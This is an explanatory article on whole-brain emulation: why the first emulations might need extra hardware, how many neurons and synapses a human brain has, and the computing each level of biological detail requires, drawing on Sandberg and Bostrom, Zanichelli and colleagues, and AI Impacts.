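# Whole-brain emulation and the extra hardware that early brain simulations need

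## What is whole-brain emulation, and why might the first one need extra hardware?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain would because it goes through the same internal steps. To make one, researchers would preserve a brain after death, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices finely enough to trace every connection, use the images to build a database of the brain's parts, and simulate those parts on a computer as one connected system. The best-known technical treatment of the idea is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that came out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nobody has yet done this for a mammal. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals such as roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit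 flies, with work on mice and humans still at the proof-of-concept stage.

When a human emulation could arrive depends partly on computing power. The first working emulation may be inefficient, because its builders may include biology that turns out not to matter and may run it on machines designed for something else. In that case, it would need a bigger computer than a mature emulation would, and forecasts that assume an efficient emulation would give dates that are too early.

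### Neurons and the machines that model them

Most neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and complete connectomes of the adult fruit fly now exist. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Even a perfect connectome leaves much unknown about how strong each synapse is and how easily each neuron fires, because electron microscope images reveal little about the molecules that set these properties.

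Anyone who models a neuron has to choose how much biological detail to keep. A point neuron model ignores the cell's shape and usually tracks only one or two changing quantities. In the simplest common version, incoming current raises a voltage, which leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets. A compartment model divides the neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane). Finer models add chemical concentrations, then proteins, then single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom number these levels of detail from 1, a high-level program with no neurons in it, to 11, quantum interactions within and between molecules. Networks of spiking point neurons are at level 4, compartment models are at level 5, and level 6 adds the concentrations of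 neurotransmitters and other small molecules.

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, the number of arithmetic steps on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. Memory holds the current state of every neuron and synapse in the model. Memory bandwidth is how much data a processor can read from or write to that memory per second, and when it is low, the processor has to wait for data. The real-time factor is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity, so a factor of 1 is real time and a factor of 100 is a hundred times slower. A machine with modest FLOP/s can still run a big model slowly, but running slowly reduces the memory needed much less, since the whole model has to fit somewhere. Any claim about the hardware an emulation needs therefore has to specify a speed.

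### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by imitating the other machine's low-level functions. They use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches the internal causal dynamics that produce those results.

They define simulation and emulation formally. One system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and it produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance, when both start from matching states. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Programmers can therefore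 store and order the states however they like, provided that each original state has exactly one counterpart and the counterparts follow one another in the same way.

No model could match every spike in a real brain for long, because brains are noisy and very probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then do something the original brain might have done.

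Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce convincing new entries with the writer's style and opinions. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different inner workings could have produced the same text.

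The diary example makes matching outputs sound like a cheap trick, which is a bit unfair. A functional model, one that matches what a piece of brain does from input to output without reproducing how its cells do it, can be very good at its job. A program that finds edges in an image does part of the work of the retina, and there isn't a cell in it. (Neuroscientists also use "simulation" loosely, for any run of a neuron model on a computer. The large "brain simulations" on supercomputers get their name from that looser sense.)

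An emulation reproduces causal steps only at a chosen level of detail. Someone who emulates an old computer copies the bits in its memory and the way the processor changes them, but ignores the underlying electronics. This works when behaviour at the larger scale does not depend on the details of the smaller one, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without tracking its atoms, but to predict a turbulent fluid they must simulate the smaller scales too. Whether the brain has scale separation, and at which level, is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if it does not.

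### Where the extra hardware would go

Hardware overhead is the amount of hardware the first working version of an ability needs, divided by the amount a later, efficient version needs to run at the same speed. As a hypothetical example, if the first version needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the efficient one needs 10¹⁶, the overhead is 100. Three kinds of waste can contribute, and their effects multiply, so a tenfold excess from each would produce a thousandfold overhead.

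One reason the first emulation might need extra hardware is that its builders would keep biological details they don't know they can leave out. If a modeller cannot tell whether the chemistry inside a synapse matters, the safe course is to model it. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason, and point out that the roadmap's estimates for a human brain span fifteen orders of magnitude. To find out whether a detail is needed, modellers have to remove it from a working model and see whether anything changes, but no working model of a whole human brain exists.

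Another reason the first emulation might need extra hardware is a poor fit between the task and the software and machines that run it. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a simulation of a motor neuron that ran about ten times faster on a reconfigurable chip than in ordinary software, and a climate modelling study in which custom processors cut the cost 24- to 34-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size. They estimate that a mouse brain needs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single current graphics processor can do the arithmetic, but the largest holds 288 gigabytes, roughly a quarter to a seventh of the memory needed. Hardware chosen for FLOP/s alone would therefore leave much of its processing capacity idle.

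The remaining kind of waste comes from simulating each cell when a shorter computation would give the same result. If a thousand neurons together do something that a few lines of code could do, a neuron-level emulation still has to update all thousand, no matter how well its programmers understand what the neurons are for.

Savings from better software or a better chip leave the emulation intact, because its states and rule stay the same. Removing unnecessary detail moves the model to a coarser level, and it remains an emulation as long as that level has scale separation.

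Replacing a thousand neurons with a shortcut removes the causal steps at the level of neurons and leaves a functional model in their place. The result might count as an emulation at a coarser level, but Sandberg and Bostrom think a cut-off above the single neuron is less likely than one at synapses or molecules. John Fiala, a participant in their workshop, judged that capturing what is specific to an individual brain takes at least level 4, the spiking network. Replacing the whole cortex with shortcuts might produce a mind with human abilities, but probably not a copy of the person. Sandberg and Bostrom allow different levels of detail in different parts of one system, so a functional model of the retina could feed an emulated cortex.

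An overhead figure that compares a neuron-level emulation with an efficient functional model reflects both how wasteful the first emulation is and how much less hardware would be needed without emulation.

### Who first argued that early versions would be wasteful

The argument relies on older estimates of the brain's computing power. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) estimated it in several ways. Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate gave about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Dividing the brain's usable power, about 10 watts, by the energy needed to move a nerve impulse one millimetre, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, gave a ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁵. Scaling up from the work that the retina does gave only 10¹² to 10¹⁴, which Merkle noted agreed well with a fuller treatment in Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988).

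Merkle attributed that gap of about two orders of magnitude to the difference in units. An addition in the retina estimate seemed to him a more powerful operation than the firing of a synapse, so he was not surprised that the brain performed fewer additions. In hindsight, the gap looks like a measure of how much extra computation it takes to simulate mechanisms cell by cell, but Merkle did not interpret it that way or claim that the first brain-like machines would be inefficient.

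Merkle came close to this idea in two other texts that year. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), he argued that engineers could copy the local function of each part of the brain and connect the parts correctly without ever understanding the "grand pattern". The later argument also assumes that a working copy could come before understanding, but Merkle didn't say that such a copy would need extra hardware. In his Xerox report, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), he did call general-purpose chips wasteful, but for processing microscope images of a brain, not for running one.

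*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) extrapolates from the retina to estimate that the whole brain's work would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or about 1,000 per neuron. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. His estimate was for "very efficient programs" that imitate what assemblies of a thousand neurons do in aggregate. He added that a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. He didn't say whether programs that simulate individual neurons would come before programs that imitate only their combined function.

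*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compares Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second with Bostrom's own estimate for simulating every neuron individually. Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, signals at 100 per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The thousandfold difference is the saving from replacing thousand-neuron modules with something that needs less computation. Bostrom thought that people who knew enough to wire up a working artificial brain would also be able to make such replacements. But unless they could build the modules without first building a whole brain, he argued, the saving would become available only after human-equivalent artificial intelligence already existed. The first system would then need the full 10¹⁷ operations per second. If computing power doubles every twelve to eighteen months,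 as he assumed, a thousandfold increase takes ten to fifteen years.

This is the earliest of these texts to make the argument explicitly, but the argument depends on that "unless". It also concerns human-level AI built on the brain's principles, which need not be an emulation of any person's brain.

Ten years later Sandberg and Bostrom made a related point about emulation itself, writing, "Early WBE may require lower-level simulation than later forms". Bostrom's 1998 argument was about cell-by-cell mechanism, whereas the roadmap argues that early builders might include more detail than necessary because they might lack the experience and test systems to tell which elements are strictly necessary. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected emulation to need levels 4 to 6. Two thought that elements from levels 8 and 9, the states of protein complexes and their distribution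 in the cell, might be necessary at first, with mature emulations running mostly at levels 4 and 5. Since only two people held this view, the poll is weak evidence for it.

### Why the overhead might be small

A simple model may be enough from the start. In 1998, Bostrom called it a good bet that simple standardised elements could replace the brain's neurons, and he expected anyone able to simulate a brain neuron by neuron to have found at least some optimisations by then. Two participants in the 2007 workshop were more optimistic than the rest about high-level models. If they are right, the first emulation might run on point neurons, leaving little unnecessary biological detail to remove later.

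The planned order of research is another reason to doubt that the first human emulation would include much unnecessary detail. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the path to emulation into two phases, and researchers would find the right level of detail in the first, before anyone emulates a human brain. They would emulate a piece of retina, then a worm, an insect and a mouse, comparing models at several levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers would gather everything measurable about worms, zebrafish larvae and flies to learn which biological factors a faithful emulation needs. On this plan, the builders of the first human emulation would already know most of what they could leave out.

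Models of the whole fruit fly brain have correctly predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits for feeding and grooming, even though current brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. This is somewhat encouraging, but feeding and grooming are much simpler than a lifetime of human memories. A detail that a fly can do without for a few seconds may matter a great deal to a person over years, and nobody has tested whether it does.

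Engineers learned to imitate the retina, which is part of the brain, with little computing power and without first emulating a whole brain. Other well-studied regions could follow. The first emulation could then need less hardware for those regions, though this saving may not be usable by anyone who wants to reproduce a particular person and not just the abilities.

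## How many neurons and synapses does a human brain have?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and probably 180 to 320 trillion synapses. The neuron figure comes from direct counts, and the counts for the nine healthy brains discussed below are all within a third of it. The synapse figure is partly a guess, because good measurements cover only the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, and whole-brain estimates are scaled up from those measurements.

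These counts largely determine how much memory a simulation needs. The amount of arithmetic also depends on how often signals cross the synapses.

### Counting cells in a dissolved brain

Researchers used to count brain cells one region at a time, by a method called stereology. They cut the tissue into thin sections, counted the cells inside small three-dimensional boxes placed at random in the sections, and scaled the count up to the volume of the region. This works best where cell density is fairly even, but density varies far too much across a whole brain.

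*The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) reports that for half a century people believed the brain had about 100 billion neurons. Counts from individual brain regions were compatible with that figure but gave it little support. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, records a 1997 stereological study that found 15 to 31 billion neurons in the neocortex, with an average of 21 billion, and puts the likely total for the brain at 95 to 100 billion. Other studies of the cortex had found as few as 3 billion. One study found 70 billion neurons in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and another found 101 billion.

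Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, avoided the problem of uneven density by destroying the tissue's structure. They ground up pieces of preserved brain in detergent, which broke the cells open but left their nuclei intact, and shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly mixed. A dye that binds to DNA made the nuclei visible under a microscope. The team counted the nuclei in a small known volume of the liquid and scaled the count up to the total volume. Each nucleus came from one cell, so this gave the number of cells of all kinds.

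To find out what share of the cells were neurons, the team added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein present in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron but not in glia, the brain's supporting cells. They checked at least 500 nuclei in each sample. Processing one brain took four to six weeks.

The four brains came from men aged 50 to 71 who had died of non-neurological causes. The brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons and ranged from 78.8 to 95.4 billion. The true figure should be slightly higher, because the antibody misses a few types of neuron and the team left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Azevedo and colleagues thought the missed types were too rare to matter.

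The same brains had about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, most of them glia. No one knows whether an emulation would have to include glia. If it did, the extra cells might need less computation than their number suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that calcium signals in glia take seconds or more, so a model could update them less often than spikes.

### How much four brains can show

Four brains can't fix an average very precisely. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, an article in the journal *Brain*, calculated how imprecise the 86 billion figure is. He used the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval:

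mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of brains, s is the standard deviation of their neuron counts, and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. With four brains t is 3.182, and s was 8.1 billion, so the margin of error is about 13 billion. The average for healthy men could therefore lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. (This is the uncertainty in the average. Individual men will vary more widely.)

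Goriely found only one other study that had counted the neurons in whole human brains. Neuroscientist Roberto Lent's group published it in 2013 and used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84. The counts ranged from 62.1 to 72.1 billion and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion.

The two intervals barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Brain size might explain some of it. The men's brains weighed 1,509 grams on average and the women's 1,291. If the number of neurons increases in proportion to weight, the women's brains would average about 79 billion neurons at the men's average weight. But the five women's brains showed no sign of such a trend, and the second-lightest had the most neurons.

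Age looks like a weak explanation too. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of neocortical neurons differs by less than 10% between the ages of 20 and 90, whereas the women's average was 22% below the men's. That figure for age doesn't cover the cerebellum, though, where most neurons are. Goriely also says each laboratory may have made its own errors, for example through differences in dissection or in the delay after death. He asked the 2009 team for their data several times and got no answer.

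Lent, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, replied in the same journal with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defends the estimate by stressing how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, though he too recommends using neuron counts cautiously. Christopher von Bartheld also replied. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (Darwinian Conservatism, 2026), he conceded that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but thought rough estimates and ranges were still worth having.

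Goriely seems right about the statistics, since 86 billion is the average neuron count from the brains of four Brazilian men. But the dispute hardly matters for hardware, because the highest of the nine counts is only about one and a half times the lowest, while published estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain span fifteen orders of magnitude.

### Most neurons are in the cerebellum

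The neurons are very unevenly distributed, as Azevedo and colleagues' averages show:

| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 16.3 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Cerebellum | 69.0 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Everything else they counted | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 8% |

The number of neurons in the cortex is less certain than it looks in the table. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study the highest individual count was at least about twice the lowest.

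Language, planning and memory for events depend heavily on the cortex, so someone who wanted only those abilities might try to omit the cerebellum or replace it with a functional model. If the computation needed for a simulation depends mainly on the number of neurons, omitting the cerebellum would remove four-fifths of it. Zanichelli and colleagues say that experts disagree about whether an emulation could isolate regions such as the cortex or cerebellum, or would need the whole brain and perhaps the body.

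The saving would be smaller in a simulation whose hardware needs depend mainly on the number of synapses. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which receive only a handful of synapses each. If all 69 billion cerebellar neurons received five synapses, the total would be about 0.35 trillion, or roughly 0.2% of the number in the neocortex. The true total must be higher, because the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, though far less numerous, receive up to 200,000 synapses each.

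### Counting synapses

Dissolving the tissue destroys the synapses, so researchers have to count them in sections. Synapses are also too small to count reliably with an ordinary microscope, and an electron microscope can examine only a tiny part of the brain.

The most careful estimate for humans is an average of 164 trillion synapses in the whole neocortex, from Tang and colleagues (2001), *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*. They took one randomly chosen hemisphere from each of five young men and divided its neocortex into four regions. They then measured each region's volume and multiplied it by the region's synapse density, which they estimated using electron microscopy.

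Synapses might disappear between death and preservation, which would make the count too low. To check, the team kept the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in conditions like those normally used for human bodies. After two days, synapse density was 3.9% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The standard deviation among the five men was about 28 trillion synapses, or 17% of the average. Tang and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the variance to sampling only a few small blocks from each brain. The remaining third corresponds to real differences of about 10% between people. Applying Goriely's formula to these five brains gives a range of about 130 to 200 trillion for the average.

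Pakkenberg and colleagues give a rounder figure of 150 trillion synapses for the neocortex. They also found that age affected every structure they estimated, including synapses, and that sex had larger effects. Five young men are therefore a narrow sample for a figure that people apply to everyone.

Secondary sources often introduce further errors. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes a 2005 article that gives the neocortex 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. That makes 140 trillion synapses, which fits the measurements. But the article also gives a density of about a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre of cortex, and at that density 150 trillion synapses would fill only 150 cubic centimetres. Azevedo and colleagues found that cortical grey matter, which contains the neurons, makes up 42% of a 1.5-kilogram brain, or roughly 600 cubic centimetres. The average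 density must therefore be closer to a quarter of a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre.

*SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* gives about a billion synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or a trillion per cubic centimetre. Multiplying that density by the volume of human grey matter would give 600 trillion synapses, about four times too many.

Another source of confusion is whether to count each synapse once or twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two neurons. Halving is correct if the figure per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses. But multiplying the 2005 article's 7,000 synapses per neuron by 20 billion neurons already gives the right total, so halving it would miss half the synapses.

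### Scaling up to the whole brain

*Scale of the Human Brain*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, estimates the number of synapses in the whole brain from the number in the neocortex. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, so if synapses are spread in proportion to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex uses only about 44% of the brain's energy, so if synapses are spread in proportion to energy use, the whole brain has 2.3 times as many. Starting from 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, AI Impacts gets 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain. Starting from Tang and colleagues' 164 trillion would give about 210 to 380 trillion.

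Neither proportion is very convincing. The volume includes white matter, which is mostly long-distance fibres and has few synapses. Cells also use energy for much besides synapses. AI Impacts called the result a guess and knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex.

If the guess is roughly right, a simulation of only the neocortex would need about a fifth of the brain's neurons but 44% to 80% of its synapses.

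Many popular accounts give a looser range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. AI Impacts traced versions of it to a website that cites no source and to a Wikipedia article that multiplied 7,000 synapses per neuron by 100 billion neurons to get 7 × 10¹⁴. The 7,000 figure is for neocortical neurons, but the article had apparently applied it to the whole brain, including the granule cells. The article also gave 10¹⁵ synapses for a three-year-old, falling to between 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴ in adults.

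A common textbook figure also leads to an estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses. *Topological Properties of Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks*, for instance, gives each human neuron around ten thousand synapses, and multiplying that by 100 billion neurons gives 10¹⁵. For an adult brain, the measurements favour the lower part of the range and do not require a total as high as 10¹⁵, though AI Impacts suspects that people who quote 10¹⁴ for the whole brain are just assuming that the neocortex has nearly all the synapses.

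### How often signals cross synapses

Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of synaptic events per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does this with a rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. (TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is a measure of how fast a computer can follow links in a network.)

- Low end: 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10¹³ events per second
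- High end: 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ events per second

The high end is about 36 times the low end. The firing rate accounts for a factor of 20 and the synapse count for less than 2, so a better synapse count would barely narrow the range.

The calculation also assumes that neurons with many synapses fire as often as neurons with few, but AI Impacts points out that they may not. Since most neurons are granule cells, the average firing rate over all neurons mostly reflects the rate of granule cells, while most synapses are probably in the cortex. A proper estimate would weight each neuron's firing rate by its number of synapses.

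The brain's energy use provides a separate check on firing rates. A spike lets charged atoms flow across the cell membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. The brain's power supply is limited, so its neurons can't all fire rapidly all the time. Using Peter Lennie's 2003 energy budget, AI Impacts estimates that spikes and maintaining resting voltages together account for around 40% of the brain's energy use.

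Merkle calculates a ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second from the energy needed to move an impulse one millimetre. Divided among AI Impacts' 180 to 320 trillion synapses, that is 6 to 11 signals per second at each synapse. But this holds only if an impulse passes about one synapse per millimetre. The *SynEM* figures for mouse cortex give at least four kilometres of output fibre and about a billion synapses in each cubic millimetre, or roughly one synapse every four micrometres of fibre. At that spacing, an impulse would pass 250 synapses per millimetre, and Merkle's ceiling would rise to 5 × 10¹⁷ events per second. A useful limit has to include the energy that the synapses themselves use, which Merkle's calculation leaves out.

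The firing rate also affects the argument that early brain-like machines would be wasteful. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second assumed 100 signals per second at every synapse, fifty times AI Impacts' upper figure of two. At that lower rate, his estimate would fall to about 2 × 10¹⁵, and the gap between it and Moravec's estimate would shrink from a thousandfold to about twentyfold. The reduction applies only to an event-driven simulation, which does work at a synapse when a spike arrives, and not to a program that updates every synapse at every time step.

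### Humans and smaller animals

A human brain has more synapses per neuron than a fruit fly brain. Scientific American reports that the first complete map of an adult fly brain has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, or about 360 per neuron. A human brain has roughly 620,000 times as many neurons but about 4 to 6 million times as many synapses. If synapses take up most of a simulation's memory, scaling up the memory for a fly simulation by the number of neurons alone would underestimate the human requirement by a factor of six to ten.

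The mouse brain, which has tens of millions of neurons, is an uncertain point of comparison even though mice are widely used in laboratories. *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain* compares published cell counts for the same brain regions and finds that they differ by a median factor of 1.8, and in some cases by a factor of 13.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Several thousand | Very well: biologists have traced the whole nervous system |
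| Fruit fly (adult) | 139,000 | About 50 million | Well: complete maps exist, but of very few individuals |
| Mouse | Tens of millions | About 1 billion per cubic millimetre of cortex | Moderately: regional counts often disagree and no complete map exists |
| Human | About 86 billion (62 to 95 billion in nine brains) | 150 to 164 trillion in the neocortex; perhaps 180 to 320 trillion in all | Neurons: to within about a third. Synapses: measured in the neocortex of a few people, a guess elsewhere |

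## How much computing does each level of biological detail require?

An efficient program could simulate a human brain as simple point neurons in real time with around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Models with realistic ion channels need between 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP/s, depending mostly on how many compartments each neuron has, and models of the chemistry inside cells might need 10²⁵ or more. Nobody knows which level of detail would be enough for an emulation. Even for the same point-neuron model, one program can do hundreds or thousands of times as much arithmetic as another.

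### The roadmap's estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power each level requires by multiplying the number of things a model has to track by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. They estimated memory by multiplying the number of things by the bytes needed to store each one. Their figures, which they called "quite debatable", are for simulating a human brain in real time.

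| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking point neurons | 10¹⁵ synapses | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Compartment models | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10,000 | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Small molecules | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteins and gene expression | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
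| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10,000 | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Positions of protein complexes | 10²¹ states and positions | 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The update rates depend on how fast the biology changes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation should probably resolve spikes to within about a millisecond. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a model that includes them needs around 10,000 steps per second.

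Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from the roadmap, which covers levels 3 to 9. Including level 10 would widen the range to 28 orders of magnitude, but nobody is likely to run a brain at that level. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover a few billionths of a second or less, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect them to supply data for coarser models. Level 3 is unlikely to be chosen for emulating a person because it averages away the activity of individual neurons. Even levels 4 to 6, the favourites in the workshop poll, require anywhere from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a factor of ten million.

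In the table, going from point neurons to compartments multiplies the arithmetic by ten thousand but increases the memory by only a quarter. A machine that can run the simpler model in real time might therefore also fit the more detailed one in memory, but run it very slowly.

Some of the roadmap's figures don't follow from their inputs. At level 4, the inputs multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not 10¹⁸. This error doesn't matter much because the roadmap also assumes too many synapses, 10¹⁵. With AI Impacts' estimate of 180 to 320 trillion, the same calculation gives 2 to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom say that each compartment takes 1,000 operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹ FLOP/s. But they treat the 1,000 operations as a single step and multiply by 10,000 steps per second.

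An appendix to the roadmap gives only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for nearly the same compartment model, apparently because it treats the operations needed to simulate a millisecond as those needed for a second. The same entry lists the memory as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, though 10¹⁵ compartments at 14 bytes each come to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the 10²⁸ figure as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

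The figures for levels 6 to 8 are probably too high for a different reason. Sandberg and Bostrom allow as many operations for each chemical concentration as for a whole compartment at level 5, and they update every concentration 10,000 times a second. Yet they also say that gene expression takes minutes to hours and could be simulated in longer steps. Updating the 10¹⁹ concentrations at level 7 once a second would require 10²² FLOP/s, no more than the compartment model. The real saving would be smaller, because some of the chemistry in a neuron takes less than a millisecond.

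### What the table implies about overhead

Two workshop participants thought it possible that an early emulation would need elements from levels 8 and 9 and a mature one would run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The table gives an idea of the overhead in that case. Running the whole brain at level 8 takes 100,000 times as much computing as running it at level 5, and running it at level 9 takes a trillion times as much as running it at level 4.

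But the participants were talking about elements, and builders could restrict the extra chemistry to places where they suspected it mattered. If they modelled 1% of the brain at level 8 and the rest at level 5, they would need about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a thousand times the level 5 figure. Modelling even one part in 100,000 of the brain at level 8 would double the computing required. On the roadmap's numbers, a small amount of unnecessary chemistry would create a large overhead, although slower updates would shrink it.

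### What a model neuron costs

The simplest common point neuron, whose voltage leaks and resets, is called the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Zanichelli and colleagues put its cost at 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. For a human brain, that gives:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 4 to 40 operations × 1,000 milliseconds ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This covers the neurons but none of the work at their synapses.

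The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from 1952, describes how a spike arises. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley based it on experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. It has separate currents for sodium, potassium and a general leak, and the sodium and potassium channels have gates that open and close at voltage-dependent rates. At the time, calculating one spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked machine. The model has at least four changing quantities, and simulating it takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

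In 2003 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published a model that has only two variables and needs much less computing. He derived it from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations by identifying which features of their behaviour determine the pattern of spikes. In his own comparison, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, his model takes 13 operations to simulate one millisecond, while Hodgkin-Huxley takes 1,200. His model shows 21 features of real neurons, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley.

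This is a small example of the pattern expected from the overhead argument, since the detailed model came half a century before the efficient one and made it possible. The example is imperfect because Louis Lapicque had proposed an even simpler model in 1907, long before anyone understood ion channels. The reduction in computing is also disputed, because Izhikevich's model can behave differently when the time step changes, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond for high accuracy.

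Compartment models usually apply Hodgkin-Huxley-type equations to each segment, or compartment, of a neuron, so the computing they need depends on the number of segments. Modellers often make each segment a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades to about 37% of its starting value. That allows segments of 100 to 200 micrometres in a plain stretch of fibre, but heavily branched neurons need segments of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed one compartment per synapse, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five are thought to be enough in many situations.

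| Neuron model | Operations per millisecond | Whole human brain, without synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 10²¹ FLOP/s |

The last two rows are both at level 5 but differ by a factor of 2,000. Even if we knew that an emulation needs compartment models, we would still be very uncertain about how much computing it requires.

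### When to update a synapse

A human brain has at least 2,000 times as many synapses as neurons, so even a very simple synapse model can account for most of the computing. In the simplest version, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith (2020) counts this as one operation per spike in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Real synapses produce a current that rises and then fades, and Carlsmith cites an engineer's estimate that modeling this takes 40 operations.

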